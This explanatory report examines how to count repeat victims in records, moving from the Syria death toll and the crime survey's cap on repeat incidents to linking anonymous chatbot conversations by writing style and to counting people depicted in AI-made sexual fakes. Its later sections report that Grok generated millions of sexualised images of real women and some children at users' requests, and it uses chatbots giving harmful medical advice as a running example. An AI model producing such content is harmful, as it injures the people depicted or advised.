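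*Unique Entity Estimation with Application to the Syrian Conflict* (Chen, Shrivastava and Steorts, 2017) estimates the number of victims without sorting all the records into groups. Chen and colleagues used about 354,000 records from four databases, three of which HRDAG had also used. A random sample of the 63 billion possible pairs would have contained very few matches, so they used hashing to select about 450,000 pairs of similar records. Software trained on HRDAG's human decisions classified each pair, and they used the resulting links to estimate the number of separate people in the whole collection.

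Their estimate was 191,874, give or take 1,772. Duke Today's *Making Sense of Syria's Murky Death Toll* describes the resulting range, 190,102 to 193,646, as 95% certain. But Chen and colleagues call the 1,772 a standard deviation, which would make the 95% range about twice as wide, roughly 188,400 to 195,300.

The two totals differ by only 505, but this agreement is less reassuring because the software had learned from HRDAG's reviewers and would probably repeat some of their mistakes. The software could produce an estimate in as little as two minutes, while the human review took months. But a family can't use an estimate of the total to find out which records concern their son.

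HRDAG couldn't match another 51,953 records, 14% of those it had received, because they lacked a name, date or place of death. A record of an unnamed man might describe someone already on the list or someone new. The total of 191,369 would rise to 243,322 if each of these records described a different new victim. Price and colleagues excluded the incomplete records from the count but insisted that the people in them deserve acknowledgement. HRDAG relies on a separate statistical estimate of the victims missing from the matched list to account for such deaths.

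Some of these records may be recoverable. A visiting student at HRDAG searched the free-text notes for missing provinces. When tested on records whose province was already known, the method was right 74% of the time. One difficulty was that a phrase such as "Aleppo Homs road" could refer to a place in either province. HRDAG concluded that the method needed more work, since a wrong province could cause a false match or hide a true one.

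Victim counts can also change long after the events. In 2013, HRDAG counted 92,901 killings in the first 26 months of the period. A year later, it counted 116,046 for the same months, a quarter more, even though it used three sources instead of eight. The sources had documented more deaths and learned more about those already on their lists, and HRDAG had improved its matching. HRDAG could correct its count only because it went back to the individual records, which a company couldn't do if it kept only its totals.

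### A survey that stopped counting at five

The Crime Survey for England and Wales avoids most of the matching problem by asking people how many crimes they experienced in the past year. If a woman reports that her husband assaulted her thirteen times, nobody has to work out whether thirteen records concern the same person. For years, however, the official estimates would have counted only five of those assaults.

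The limit applied to a series, meaning similar incidents in similar circumstances, probably committed by the same people. A series of six, ten or thirteen reported crimes was counted as five, according to Lancaster University's summary of research by Sylvia Walby, Jude Towers and Brian Francis. Walby and her colleagues objected that this made violent crime, particularly violence against women, look much rarer than it was.

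A similar rule would badly distort the records of the dosing fault. A company that counts at most five harms per person would record fifty harms if fifty people each missed one dose, but only five if one man missed fifty doses. In the second case, a company that wanted only the total number of harms would undercount them, and one that gave priority to the worst-off victim would see only a tenth of his losses.

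The cap limited how much a few respondents could swing the national estimate from year to year. Each survey respondent represents many people who weren't interviewed. If one respondent stands for a thousand people and reports sixty assaults, she adds 60,000 to the estimate without the cap and 5,000 with it. Without the cap, violence would seem to have fallen sharply if the next year's sample included nobody like her.

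The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces the estimates, agreed to change the rule after a public consultation. ONS (2016) described the limit of five as arbitrary and promised a higher one for each type of crime, set at the 98th percentile of the number of incidents per victim. If 98% of assault victims reported twelve incidents or fewer, the limit for assault would be twelve, and if a woman reported sixty assaults, twelve would be counted. ONS began using the new rule in January 2019 and recalculated its earlier figures. Elkin (2019), in *Continuing improvements to crime statistics*, defended the new rule as a balance between including more of the crimes people report and keeping the figures steady enough to show trends.

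Towers, Walby and Francis replied to the proposal in *Consultation on high frequency repeat victims in the Crime Survey*, arguing that a cap at any level biases the estimates. They wanted ONS to count every reported crime and average the results over three years to smooth out the jumps. ONS rejected the averaging but promised to publish uncapped estimates separately, with warnings about their limits.

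Both sides were partly right. The Royal Statistical Society's *Social Statistics Section meeting* reports that the new rule made trends in violence more volatile, as defenders of a cap might have predicted. But the rule still excludes a great deal of harm. According to Police Professional's *Government statistics significantly underestimate VAWG, study finds*, an analysis of 19 years of survey data found that the new cap reduces measured serious domestic violence by 59% for women and 5% for men. If women suffered 1,000 such crimes and men 200, the capped figures would be 410 and 190. Women would appear to suffer about twice as many crimes as men instead of five times as many.

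A percentile limit on each person's count works worst when a small group suffers much of the harm. Suppose a chatbot harms 985 people once and fifteen people fifty times each, a total of 1,735 harms. The 98th percentile is one harm, so a company that capped each person's count there would report 1,000 harms and no repeat victims. Publishing only the number of users affected each week has the same effect as a cap of one.

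### What carries over to chatbot records

An account number is like the personal number that Phoenix recommends, except that users can create new ones themselves. A company that searches for repeat victims only by account could therefore make the same mistake as a police force that searches only by address.

Another advantage of police records is that they are about the victim even when someone else reports the harm, whereas a chatbot files the conversation under its user's account. About 10% of the Welsh reports came from someone acting for the victim, such as a relative. The Welsh study found fewer of these reports among repeat victims than among one-time victims, which surprised Correia. One possible explanation is that relatives give less accurate details, which would make their reports harder to match.

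A company may face both the police's problem and HRDAG's. A man harmed once by a chatbot might complain to the company and then tell a journalist, leaving a conversation, a complaint and a news report about the same event. If the company correctly matched all three to him but counted each as a separate harm, he would look like a repeat victim. So it has to match records of the same event before it counts events per person. Dates and times can help, but the company also needs a rule for what counts as one event. If the chatbot repeats its bad advice three times before the man skips a single pill, the company should count one harm.

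The police usually learn about a fraud only if someone reports it, whereas an AI company may have a record of the harmful conversation even if the user never complains. But the conversation often won't show whether the user followed the advice or what happened next. The company could ask a sample of users, as the Crime Survey does, how often the chatbot's advice had hurt them. It could then see how harms were distributed among the people who answered, without having to match conversations. This would work better for missed doses than for delusions, because someone who still believes what the chatbot told them is unlikely to report it as a harm.

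## Can anonymous conversations be linked by what people write?

HRDAG and the police could usually start from a name. Someone who uses a chatbot without logging in may leave only the conversation, and comparing fields doesn't work if she never mentions her name, town or family. But people also have writing habits. Ines may begin every message with "quick question", leave out apostrophes and ask for everything in bullet points, whether she is writing about her heart pills or her tax return. Software that recognised these habits could link her conversations without any identifier.

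Most researchers who have tested this see it as a threat to privacy, and they ask whether a company can still track people who avoid logging in. Accurate linking would also help a company look for repeat victims, at least where privacy law lets it link such conversations. The company's task is slightly easier than a snoop's, because it can count victims without identifying them.

### Comparing two conversations

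The highest scores come from a test set called WildAuth. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it for *The Chatbot Knows It's You* from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations in which each user has a scrambled identifier. They kept only users with at least two conversations, and dropped conversations of fewer than four turns because these gave almost no clues to who had written them. That left 1,755 conversations from 442 users. The software compares two conversations at a time and scores how likely they are to come from one person. Wang and colleagues trained it on some users and tested it on others, so it couldn't succeed by memorising individual users.

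It uses four kinds of evidence:

- Content is a numerical summary of the text, produced by a model that other researchers had trained to tell authors apart.
- Style includes word length, punctuation, common grammatical words and recurring misspellings.
- Interaction covers the time of day, the pauses between messages, and habits such as changing the subject or pasting the AI's last answer back in.
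- Personality is an estimate of traits such as extraversion. It needn't describe the user correctly, as long as it comes out about the same each time.

If the four disagree about a pair, the software gives their combined result less weight. On the hardest test, this refinement raised the score by only 0.05 percentage points, and the personality estimates raised it by only 0.82.

The tests have three levels of difficulty. The easy level uses random pairs. At the medium level, the two conversations in each different-person pair are about the same topic, so a shared topic no longer suggests a shared writer. At the hard level, the two conversations in each same-person pair are about different topics, such as finance and cooking.

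| Level | AUC, user's words only | AUC, AI's replies only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.23% | 97.11% |
| Medium | 94.92% | 93.59% |
| Hard | 92.05% | 88.65% |

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve shows how many same-person pairs the software links, and how many different-person pairs it wrongly links, as the company lowers the score it requires for a link. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 50%. An AUC of 92.05% means the software ranks the two pairs correctly about 92 times in 100, not that it identifies 92% of users.

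Like other scores based on pairs, these figures give heavy weight to the users with the most conversations. WildAuth's 1,755 conversations from 442 users form 9,315 same-person pairs, but would form only about 2,600 if they were spread evenly across users. A typical repeat victim, with two or three harmful conversations, resembles the users who affect these figures least.

### The AI's replies and the user's topic

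The most surprising result is in the column for the AI's replies. Wang and colleagues could often tell that two conversations had the same user even after removing everything the user wrote. They attribute this partly to mirroring, the tendency of chatbots to pick up a user's style. Replies also reflect what the user asked for. If Ines always asks for bullet points, the replies will usually contain them. So a company that deletes users' messages to protect their privacy but keeps the chatbot's replies may still be able to link their conversations.

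Some of the signal may be cruder, such as which language a person writes in. Wang and colleagues list two filters, on the number and length of conversations, and neither restricts language. If a test set mixes languages, a reply in Portuguese rules out most other users, but this wouldn't help a company whose users all write in English.

The topic of a conversation also affects how easy it is to match. Creative writing and role-play were easiest, because people express themselves freely. Technical help and legal advice were much harder, since different people ask for these in similar ways. But when users talked about themselves and their feelings, the same person could sound so different from one day to the next that the software classified them as two people.

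That is discouraging for a company that wants to find repeated harm. False splits are then especially likely among people in a crisis, who most need help. In the fifty missed-dose records, different people may instead be mistaken for one person, because everyone asks about the same kind of pill.

The software was also worse at telling apart people who scored high on conscientiousness, whose careful writing looked alike, and better at recognising open and extraverted users. A company that relied on it might therefore find more repeat victims among open and extraverted users simply because they are easier to recognise.

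### Finding a known user in a crowd

WildAuth's software only compares pairs chosen in advance. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, set a harder task. They imagined people who had used a chatbot under their own accounts and then switched to a service that hides their identity from the provider. The software had to match each anonymous conversation to the right earlier user or classify the writer as new.

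The two main parts of their benchmark, PromptAnonBench, are 172,509 WildChat conversations from 25,357 users and 3,989 conversations between 146 users and AI coding assistants. Pham and colleagues sorted each part by date, treated the most recent quarter as anonymous and let the software learn from the rest. They mostly compared conversations by embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

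Pham and colleagues report two rates, both counted per person rather than per conversation. The detection rate is the share of known users for whom the software correctly identified at least one conversation. The false acceptance rate is the share of new users for whom it mistook at least one conversation for a known user's. When they allowed a false acceptance rate of 10%, the software detected about 50–75% of the coding users but at most about 10% of the general chat users. Random guessing detected at most 5% of the coding users and 1% of the general chat users.

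Only about thirty coding users were both known and present in the anonymous quarter, so finding one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by about three percentage points. They were also easier to find, because the coding data has far fewer people to confuse with one another and about four times as many conversations per person, and programmers keep returning to the same project. Pham and colleagues removed file paths, web addresses and the names of users and projects, but the work stayed recognisable. Where they had no username, they counted a project with only one known user as one person. In those cases the software may be recognising a piece of work more than a person, and it could easily miss the same programmer on a new project.

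For the general chat users, 10% is well above chance but of little use for deciding who was harmed. In an anonymous crowd of 1,000 known users and 1,000 new ones, the software would correctly recognise about 100 known users at least once and mistake about 100 new ones for somebody else. It may also match some known users to the wrong person, an error the false acceptance rate doesn't include.

A privacy study can reasonably count a user as detected after one success, since a single link can expose someone, but this standard is too generous for counting harms. If the software has an independent 10% chance of recognising each of a user's ten conversations, it has a 65% chance of recognising at least one. But on average it recognises only one of the ten, so a user harmed ten times would look like someone harmed once.

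Matching is harder when conversations are further apart in time. Detection fell when the known conversations came from an earlier quarter of the data instead of the one just before the anonymous conversations, although it stayed well above chance. People's interests and the mix of known and new users both change over time, and the experiment can't show how much of the fall comes from each. Adding more old conversations didn't always help, because it also added more people to choose from. Still, in one real case, the software matched two conversations that a user had written five months apart, among more than 40,000 candidates.

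Pham and colleagues also tried to group the anonymous conversations by writer without naming anyone, which is closer to what a company counting victims would do. They scored the groups with BCubed precision and recall, described earlier, and combined the two into a BCubed F score, which is low if either is low. The groups scored about 0.45 to 0.6 for coding and 0.4 to 0.5 for general chat. Simple baselines, such as random groups, scored 0.1 to 0.3.

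A score of 0.5 could mean that, for the average conversation, half of its group comes from the same writer and half of that writer's conversations are in the group. That is an achievement for texts with a median length of about fifty words, but a list of victims with that many errors couldn't be used to send apologies. The score also depends heavily on how many conversations each person has. If everyone had exactly two, putting each conversation in its own group would score 0.67 without linking anything.

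### Recognising people from their opening messages

The first message in a conversation is useful evidence of who wrote it because the chatbot hasn't yet influenced how the user writes. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) uses twenty opening messages from each of 1,034 frequent WildChat users. Half the messages were no longer than 98 characters, about the length of one sentence.

When the writer was certain to be on the list of known users, the best method named the right person 64.2% of the time, against about 0.1% for a random guess. The method barely worked when the writer might be someone new. Its AUC for separating known users from outsiders was about 0.60, and a simpler method based on word counts reached 0.62. With the threshold set to accept 1% of outsiders' messages, the simpler method recognised 16.6% of known users' messages. At 0.01%, it recognised 2.3%.

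These AUCs are far below WildAuth's, but the tests differ. WildAuth compares each conversation with one other, whereas Patel and colleagues compared each outsider's message with the profiles of about 830 known users and kept the highest score. The outsider therefore had about 830 chances to resemble somebody. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false match, the outsider would almost certainly match at least one profile.

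The method also needs a fair amount of earlier writing from each person. When choosing among all 1,034 users, the word-count method identified the right one 39% of the time with five earlier messages from each user, 57% with ten and 62% with twenty. Someone who had only two conversations, and was harmed in both, would provide just one earlier opening message for comparison.

Even the 64.2% may overstate how well conversations can be linked, because heavy users sometimes paste the same instructions into every conversation and change only a few words, which makes them easy to recognise. Pham and colleagues removed most repeated openings from their own WildChat data after finding that many came from automated programs. The four filters that Patel and colleagues list don't remove repeats.

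### Can rewriting hide the writer?

Services that promise anonymity could rewrite messages before passing them on. Pham and colleagues tried several ways of doing this:

- StyleRemix gave every message the same formal style.
- A tool from the anonymity service OpenAnonymity replaced names and places with labels and removed quirks such as emoji and odd capital letters.
- PromptEmbad, their own invention, left the user's messages alone but added text meant to make an embedding model place the conversation under a different topic.

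None of these defences made much difference to how many users the software detected. One reason is that a person counts as detected unless a defence hides every one of their conversations. Another is that changing the style of a message doesn't change its subject. If Marta asks about a rare heart condition and a stray cat she has adopted, her questions are still about both after they are rewritten in formal English. PromptEmbad did the most to disrupt grouping, but Pham and colleagues admit that a provider who looked for the added text could get around it.

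A harsher method replaced words one at a time at random, with a mathematical limit on how much each new word could reveal about the old one. An AI model judged more than half of the resulting coding conversations unusable, and the software still detected about 40–50% of the coding users.

Patel and colleagues got a seemingly different result. When another AI model fully paraphrased the opening messages, their success rate fell from 64.2% to 42.9%. Swapping adjectives and adverbs for synonyms had almost no effect. Their method relies more on exact words than on meaning, so a full paraphrase removes much of what it uses. A 42.9% success rate still fits Pham and colleagues' finding that rewriting gives only weak protection.

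So a company counting victims could probably still link rewritten conversations, though somewhat less reliably. Users who choose such a service have also shown that they don't want anyone to link their conversations.

### Longer histories and the open web

Matching works much better when there is more text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to link people's profiles on different websites. They removed names and other direct identifiers from about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, then searched those accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99% of the links were correct, they found 45.1% of the people. An older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1%.

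In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into two periods a year apart and treated each half as a separate person. Their software matched the two halves for about a third of the users, at 99% precision. Each half could contain hundreds of comments, so the software had far more text to work with than it would in a short conversation about a pill.

In a test with film fans, people were easier to link when they had written more. Lermen and colleagues tried to match users' posts in Reddit's main film forum with the same users' posts in smaller film forums. At 90% precision, they recognised 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one of the same films in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

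A language model with web access may even find a user's name. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, studied 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own group. Another model selected thirty privacy-relevant conversations, leaving out those mostly about debugging code or correcting grammar, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. An AI agent then read all thirty, searched for public information and correctly named one member of the group.

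The logs came from at most twelve people, and Ko and colleagues didn't know who had written which session. They could check that the name belonged to someone in the group, but not how many of the 1,916 sessions that person had written. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about counting repeat victims. They also stress that their case studies show only that such identification can happen, not how often it does.

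### Why good scores can still produce mostly false links

WildAuth and most of PromptAnonBench both come from WildChat, yet one seems to show that anonymous conversations are easy to link and the other that they usually aren't. They use different subsets and software, but much of the disagreement comes from how common true matches are among the pairs the software compares (the base rate).

Suppose 5,000 people have two conversations each. The 10,000 conversations form 49,995,000 pairs, of which only 5,000 come from the same person. A test that detects 90% of the true pairs and wrongly links 1% of the others would find 4,500 true links and about 499,900 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its links would be correct.

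The next table keeps detection at 90% and changes only the false-positive rate, the share of different-person pairs that the software wrongly links.

| False-positive rate | True links | False links | Share of links that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,500 | 499,900 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,500 | 49,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,500 | 4,999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

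For 90% of its links to be correct, the company needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. With twice as many people, it would need about 1 in 200,000, because the number of pairs of conversations from the same person would double while the number from different people would roughly quadruple.

At a false-link rate of 1 in 100, each conversation would have about a hundred false links. If the company followed every chain of links, it would almost certainly conclude that one person had suffered all 10,000 harms. At 1 in 100,000, its count of victims would be close to the correct 5,000, but partly by luck, since the 500 missed links and the 500 false ones would roughly cancel out. About a quarter of the people would still be in the wrong groups.

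AUC doesn't reflect this, because it compares one true pair with one false pair, however rare true pairs are. In WildAuth's hard test, more than one in four pairs (467 of 1,724) came from the same person, compared with about one in 10,000 in the example with 10,000 conversations.

Wang and colleagues also report an F1 score of 76.15% for that test. F1 combines precision and recall as BCubed F does, but counts pairs. If precision and recall were equal, the software would have found about 356 of the 467 true pairs and wrongly linked about 111 of the other 1,257, a false-positive rate of about 8.9%. At those rates, it would make about 3,800 true links and 4.4 million false ones among the 10,000 conversations.

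A company would demand a much higher score before linking two conversations, and would then miss most of the true links. If the scores of true and false pairs followed two bell curves of equal width, software with an AUC of 92.05% would detect about 37% of true pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100, and only 1.2% at 1 in 100,000. At the lower rate, the company would find about 58 true links and 500 false ones. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and WildAuth is too small to show how the software would perform at such a low false-positive rate. The test has 1,257 different-person pairs, so software that made one mistake per 100,000 pairs would usually make none.

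Linking each conversation only to its best match, as Lermen and colleagues do, would help by limiting the 10,000 conversations to at most 10,000 links. But each true match then has to score higher than 9,998 other conversations, which is hard when the texts are short and many people ask about the same thing.

Base rates matter for longer profiles too. In most of their tests, Lermen and colleagues made sure that everyone they searched for was somewhere in the pool. They then worked out what would happen if many weren't. Let π be the share of people who have a true match in the pool. Let *t* be the share of those people whom the software matches correctly, and *w* the share whom it matches to somebody else. Finally, let *f* be the share of people without a match for whom it names someone anyway. Then

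precision = π*t* / (π*t* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*).

When π is small, nearly everyone belongs to the last group, so even a tiny *f* can produce far more wrong matches than correct ones. Lermen and colleagues report that their software would still find at least 9% of true matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

That estimate is much less certain than it sounds. Lermen and colleagues tested about 5,000 people without a match. A single wrong link among them would make *f* equal to 0.0002 and limit precision to 33%, even if the software found every true match. So the 9% must come from a setting at which the software made no wrong links in the test. Zero wrong links in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.06%, which would put precision at about 1.5%. They also warn that estimates for very rare matches vary a lot.

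A company can raise its base rate by comparing fewer people. Suppose other evidence makes it equally likely that two conversations came from one person or from two. A positive result from a test with 90% detection and 1% false positives multiplies the odds by 90, which raises the probability that one person wrote both from 50% to about 99%. For a random pair among the 10,000 conversations, the same result raises it only to 0.9%. But sisters who share an account may write more like each other than strangers do, so the false-positive rate for them could be well above 1%.

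The fifty missed-dose records fall between these cases. If 25 people had two conversations each, the test would find about 22 or 23 of the 25 true links and add about 12 false ones, so roughly two-thirds of its links would be correct. If fifty people had one conversation each, the test would still produce about 12 links, all false, and the company would wrongly think it had found several repeat victims. The test might do even worse in practice, since all fifty records concern the same subject, and the software in WildAuth scored lower when different people discussed the same topic.

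### What counts as the right answer

Measuring these error rates requires knowing who wrote each conversation, and usually nobody does. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the profile study, Lermen points out that if an account is truly anonymous, nobody can check whether the AI has found the right person. The study therefore used accounts that their owners had publicly linked or that the researchers had split themselves. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly may be easier to recognise than people trying to hide.

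WildChat tells users apart by a hashed network address, which doesn't reliably identify a person. If Viktor chats at home and then at a café, the data may show two users. If software then correctly links his conversations, that link is scored as a false positive. In the example with 10,000 conversations, suppose 10% of the people changed address between their two conversations. If a system made 4,500 true links and 500 false ones, 90% of its links would be correct, but only 81% would match the labels.

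Patel and colleagues argue that errors in these labels can only make identification harder, so their results are a cautious estimate. That is true when someone changes address, but not always when several people share one. If thirty pupils on a school network paste in the same homework question, the shared address makes them look like one user with a very consistent way of writing. Linking their conversations would then be counted as correct, even though they came from thirty different people.

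Pham and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the address with the language setting and browser details each device sends. This separates a phone from a laptop, but pupils with identical school computers may still look like one person. A woman who uses two devices now looks like two people. The usernames in their coding data are better labels, which is another reason to compare the two sets of results carefully.

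A company with millions of logged-in users could run a larger test. It could hide the logins for a sample of conversations, use software to group them by writer, and compare the groups with the logins. With enough conversations, it could measure false-positive rates far below 1 in 1,000. It would have to exclude shared accounts, because the test would count it as an error when the software correctly separated two people using the same account.

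## Can an AI recognise a harmed person who is not its user?

Writing habits, logins and devices are evidence of who was typing. They don't help identify the harmed person when that is someone the user wrote about or whose photo the user uploaded. To discover that fifty pupils had used a chatbot to write about the same teacher, a company would have to compare the details about her in their conversations.

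The same problem arises with images. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to sexualise photos of real people. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined about 20,000 images that Grok had made for some 8,500 users around that time. Many of those users must have asked for several images, but the figures don't show whether each user's images depicted one person or several. Many users can also target the same person, and Bouchaud describes several asking Grok to alter the picture in one teenager's post.

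The account that produced an image may not belong to the person who chose the victim. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some people post a photo and ask for a sexualised fake, and others make it. The most active producer made 780 files, but we can't tell from that count how many people the files depict or how many people asked for them.

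### Who is "my ex"?

In text, software has to recognise third parties from the words people use for them. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026) defines coreference as several expressions referring to the same real-world entity, as when "Sarah", "she" and "my boss" all refer to one woman. Cross-document coreference resolution means finding such links between separate texts.

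Who a relationship word refers to depends on the speaker. If 5,000 users complain about "my ex", they probably mean almost 5,000 different people. But Ines's "my ex", Marta's "my brother" and a colleague's "the new manager" may all be Viktor. Linking these mentions requires knowing who each speaker is and when they were talking, since Ines may have a different ex next year. Mistakes about users therefore lead to mistakes about third parties. If two sisters share an account and the company takes them for one woman, it may also count their two husbands as one man.

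Even a single speaker can use one word for two people. *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family in which "mom" can mean the user's mother or mother-in-law. The paper proposes that an assistant keep both candidates until other evidence shows which one the user means, because a stored wrong link looks just like a right one. A bank transfer marked "mom living expenses" wouldn't be enough, since the user might support either woman. Cheng and colleagues haven't yet built this part of their design.

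Names help more, but how much depends on the context. Suppose one person in 10,000 is called James Wilson. In a country of 60 million, the name alone leaves 6,000 candidates. If the user mentions a town of 100,000 people, about ten are left. If James teaches at a school with eighty staff, the chance that another James Wilson works there is under 1%. Fifty messages that give only the name could therefore concern fifty different men, but if they all mention that school, they probably concern the same one.

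In defamation cases, the details about a person may be false. A chatbot might tell one user that James Wilson lost his job in Leeds for theft, and another that he went to prison in Hull for fraud. Software that compared the two stories would probably count two men, even if the chatbot had invented both about the same teacher. Some people described in conversations don't exist. A user's short story may include a violent ex based on nobody, so a company that counted every person described would count fictional people as victims.

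### How well do language models match names?

Recent language models can do this well if they have enough context. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, asked five models whether two names in sources about the Mongol world referred to the same historical person, and let them answer that the evidence was insufficient. On 108 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 4.6% of the time when it saw only the names, and 99.1% of the time when it also saw what the sources reported about each person. The first score was low because the model usually declined to answer without context. On a larger set of names without context, it declined 96% of the time and was right whenever it did answer.

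Five pairs were different people with the same name. The five models got none of the 25 answers right from names alone, though refusals counted as failures. They got 24 right with context and declined to answer once. Names can also mislead a model that already has good evidence. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, told ten pairs of people apart when it saw only their descriptions, but treated each pair as one person when it also saw their names.

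A company shouldn't expect such good results from chat records, where the harmed person may be someone few sources describe, such as a user's former flatmate. Chen and Zhang used only questions for which independent sources described both people, and the models' training data may have included text about some of them.

*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation researchers, gave two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, 372 pairs of author names that shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. The models could answer "same", "different" or "unsure", and they agreed on only 157 pairs. Sonnet judged 154 pairs to be the same person, while Haiku judged only 42 to be. A company that counted victims this way could therefore get very different totals depending on which model it used.

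Both models assigned high confidence to seven matches, one of which was wrong. They had merged two researchers who had different Korean given names but had worked with the same people. A company could easily make the same mistake with two bullied pupils in one class, who have the same teachers and many of the same friends.

The task is easier when names are rarely shared. *Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.98 for grouping mentions of software products. People's names are harder to match to the right person. *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) tested eight models on about 5,000 papers by fifty authors, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had an AUC of 76%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and newer models may do better.

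Standard tests may also be easier than real conversations. Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues (2026), in *Piecing Together Cross-Document Coreference Resolution Datasets*, found that ECB+, the leading benchmark for linking mentions across documents, has some of the least varied wording of the datasets they compared. They also tested a simple rule that links mentions with the same main word. In chat records, that rule would treat every "my ex" as the same person and miss the link between "my ex" and "Viktor".

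Software can avoid some false matches by declining to choose, but it then leaves more people unidentified. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), an assistant had to work out which of several stored names a request referred to. Raising the probability required for a match from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share of requests it declined from 0.2% to 25.7%, and the assistant began to reject correct facts.

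### Copies of a file and pictures of a face

With images, software can look for copies of a file or for pictures of the same face. Ordinary hashes find only exact copies, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. One simple kind shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the next, which gives a string of ones and zeros of a fixed length, such as 64. If the strings for two pictures differ in only a few places, they are probably versions of the same picture.

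Neither kind of hash identifies people. If someone makes fifty different fakes of Noor, file matching finds fifty images, and a company that counted each distinct image as a victim would count fifty people instead of one. If someone shares one fake of five women fifty times, file matching finds one image, and the company would count one person instead of five.

Face recognition turns each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so it can link different pictures of Noor. But like software that links conversations, it can produce many false matches. Three million images with one face each form about 4.5 trillion pairs, so an error rate of one pair in a million would produce about 4.5 million false links. Sisters who look alike would cause more errors, and an image generator may alter a real face or invent one that belongs to nobody.

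Cui and colleagues used Google's Gemini to decide whether each 4chan fake showed a celebrity, and found that a single model often mistook ordinary people for famous ones. This mistake can hide a private victim among a celebrity's files. The researchers added a second model to check the first one's answers, and together the models were 88% accurate on 100 test images.

Of 24,105 files, 44% were classified as showing celebrities. These files showed 2,700 different celebrities, an average of about four files each. The ten who appeared most often averaged about 167 files each, while those outside the top fifty averaged about 2.5.

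Cui and colleagues didn't count the private people, though they believe each appeared in only a few files. Their abstract describes non-celebrities as 55.8% of "targets", but that is their share of the files. If each private person appeared in two files, private people would make up about 71% of the people targeted.

Harmed people are easier to count when files are labelled with their names. Some websites host add-on files that teach an image generator to imitate one person, and the file name often contains that person's name. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 such add-ons and cleaned up their file names to learn more about the people they imitated. Cui and colleagues found about 850 sexual add-ons shared on 4chan that imitated female celebrities, and counted 492 different targets. Counting by name works for famous people, but it would merge two private people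 with the same name.

### Files and children in police databases

Police who investigate child sexual abuse count files and children separately. According to INTERPOL's *International Child Sexual Exploitation database*, investigators have identified 42,300 victims with the help of its shared database, which contains 4.9 million files. That is about 116 files for each identified victim, but it isn't the average per child, because the database also contains files of children who haven't been identified. In October 2022, INTERPOL (2022) reported 4.3 million files and more than 30,000 identified victims, a ratio of about 143. The ratio has since fallen because the number of identified victims grew faster than the number of files.

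Investigators also group related files into series. Software suggests links between files, but linked files may not concern the same child. INHOPE's *What is the International Child Sexual Exploitation (ICSE) Database?* explains that cases may overlap because they involve the same victim, abuser or place. Two files that share only a place may concern different children. Specialists therefore combine image analysis with traditional investigation (INTERPOL, 2017). They also share information across more than seventy countries so that two police forces don't unknowingly work on the same series.

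INTERPOL's *Study finds boys and very young children at greater risk* (2018) reports on a random sample of 800 series. Sampling by series prevents a child with a thousand files in one series from being counted a thousand times. Even so, ECPAT International, a network of child protection organisations, says it is still hard to count unidentified victims accurately.

X could also group Grok's images by the photo each one started from. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post, so X can often see which photo a user wanted Grok to change. Grouping the images would show when forty fakes came from one photo, but the number of photos could still differ from the number of people, because one woman may have posted five photos of herself.

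### What did the Grok counts measure?

The widely reported totals for Grok are numbers of images. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December. They examined 525,000 images from the first week of January using two AI models, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the image was sexual, and people then checked a selection. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

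The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that studies online hate and disinformation, also included men and children. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, and Conger and colleagues report that 101 of these showed children. Scaling up gave an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

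These totals look more exact than they are. The 101 images of children in the sample are consistent with a true total between about 19,000 and 28,000, allowing only for sampling error. Mistakes in classifying the images could widen that range. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that there were "at least" 23,000, but that figure is near the middle of the range, not the minimum.

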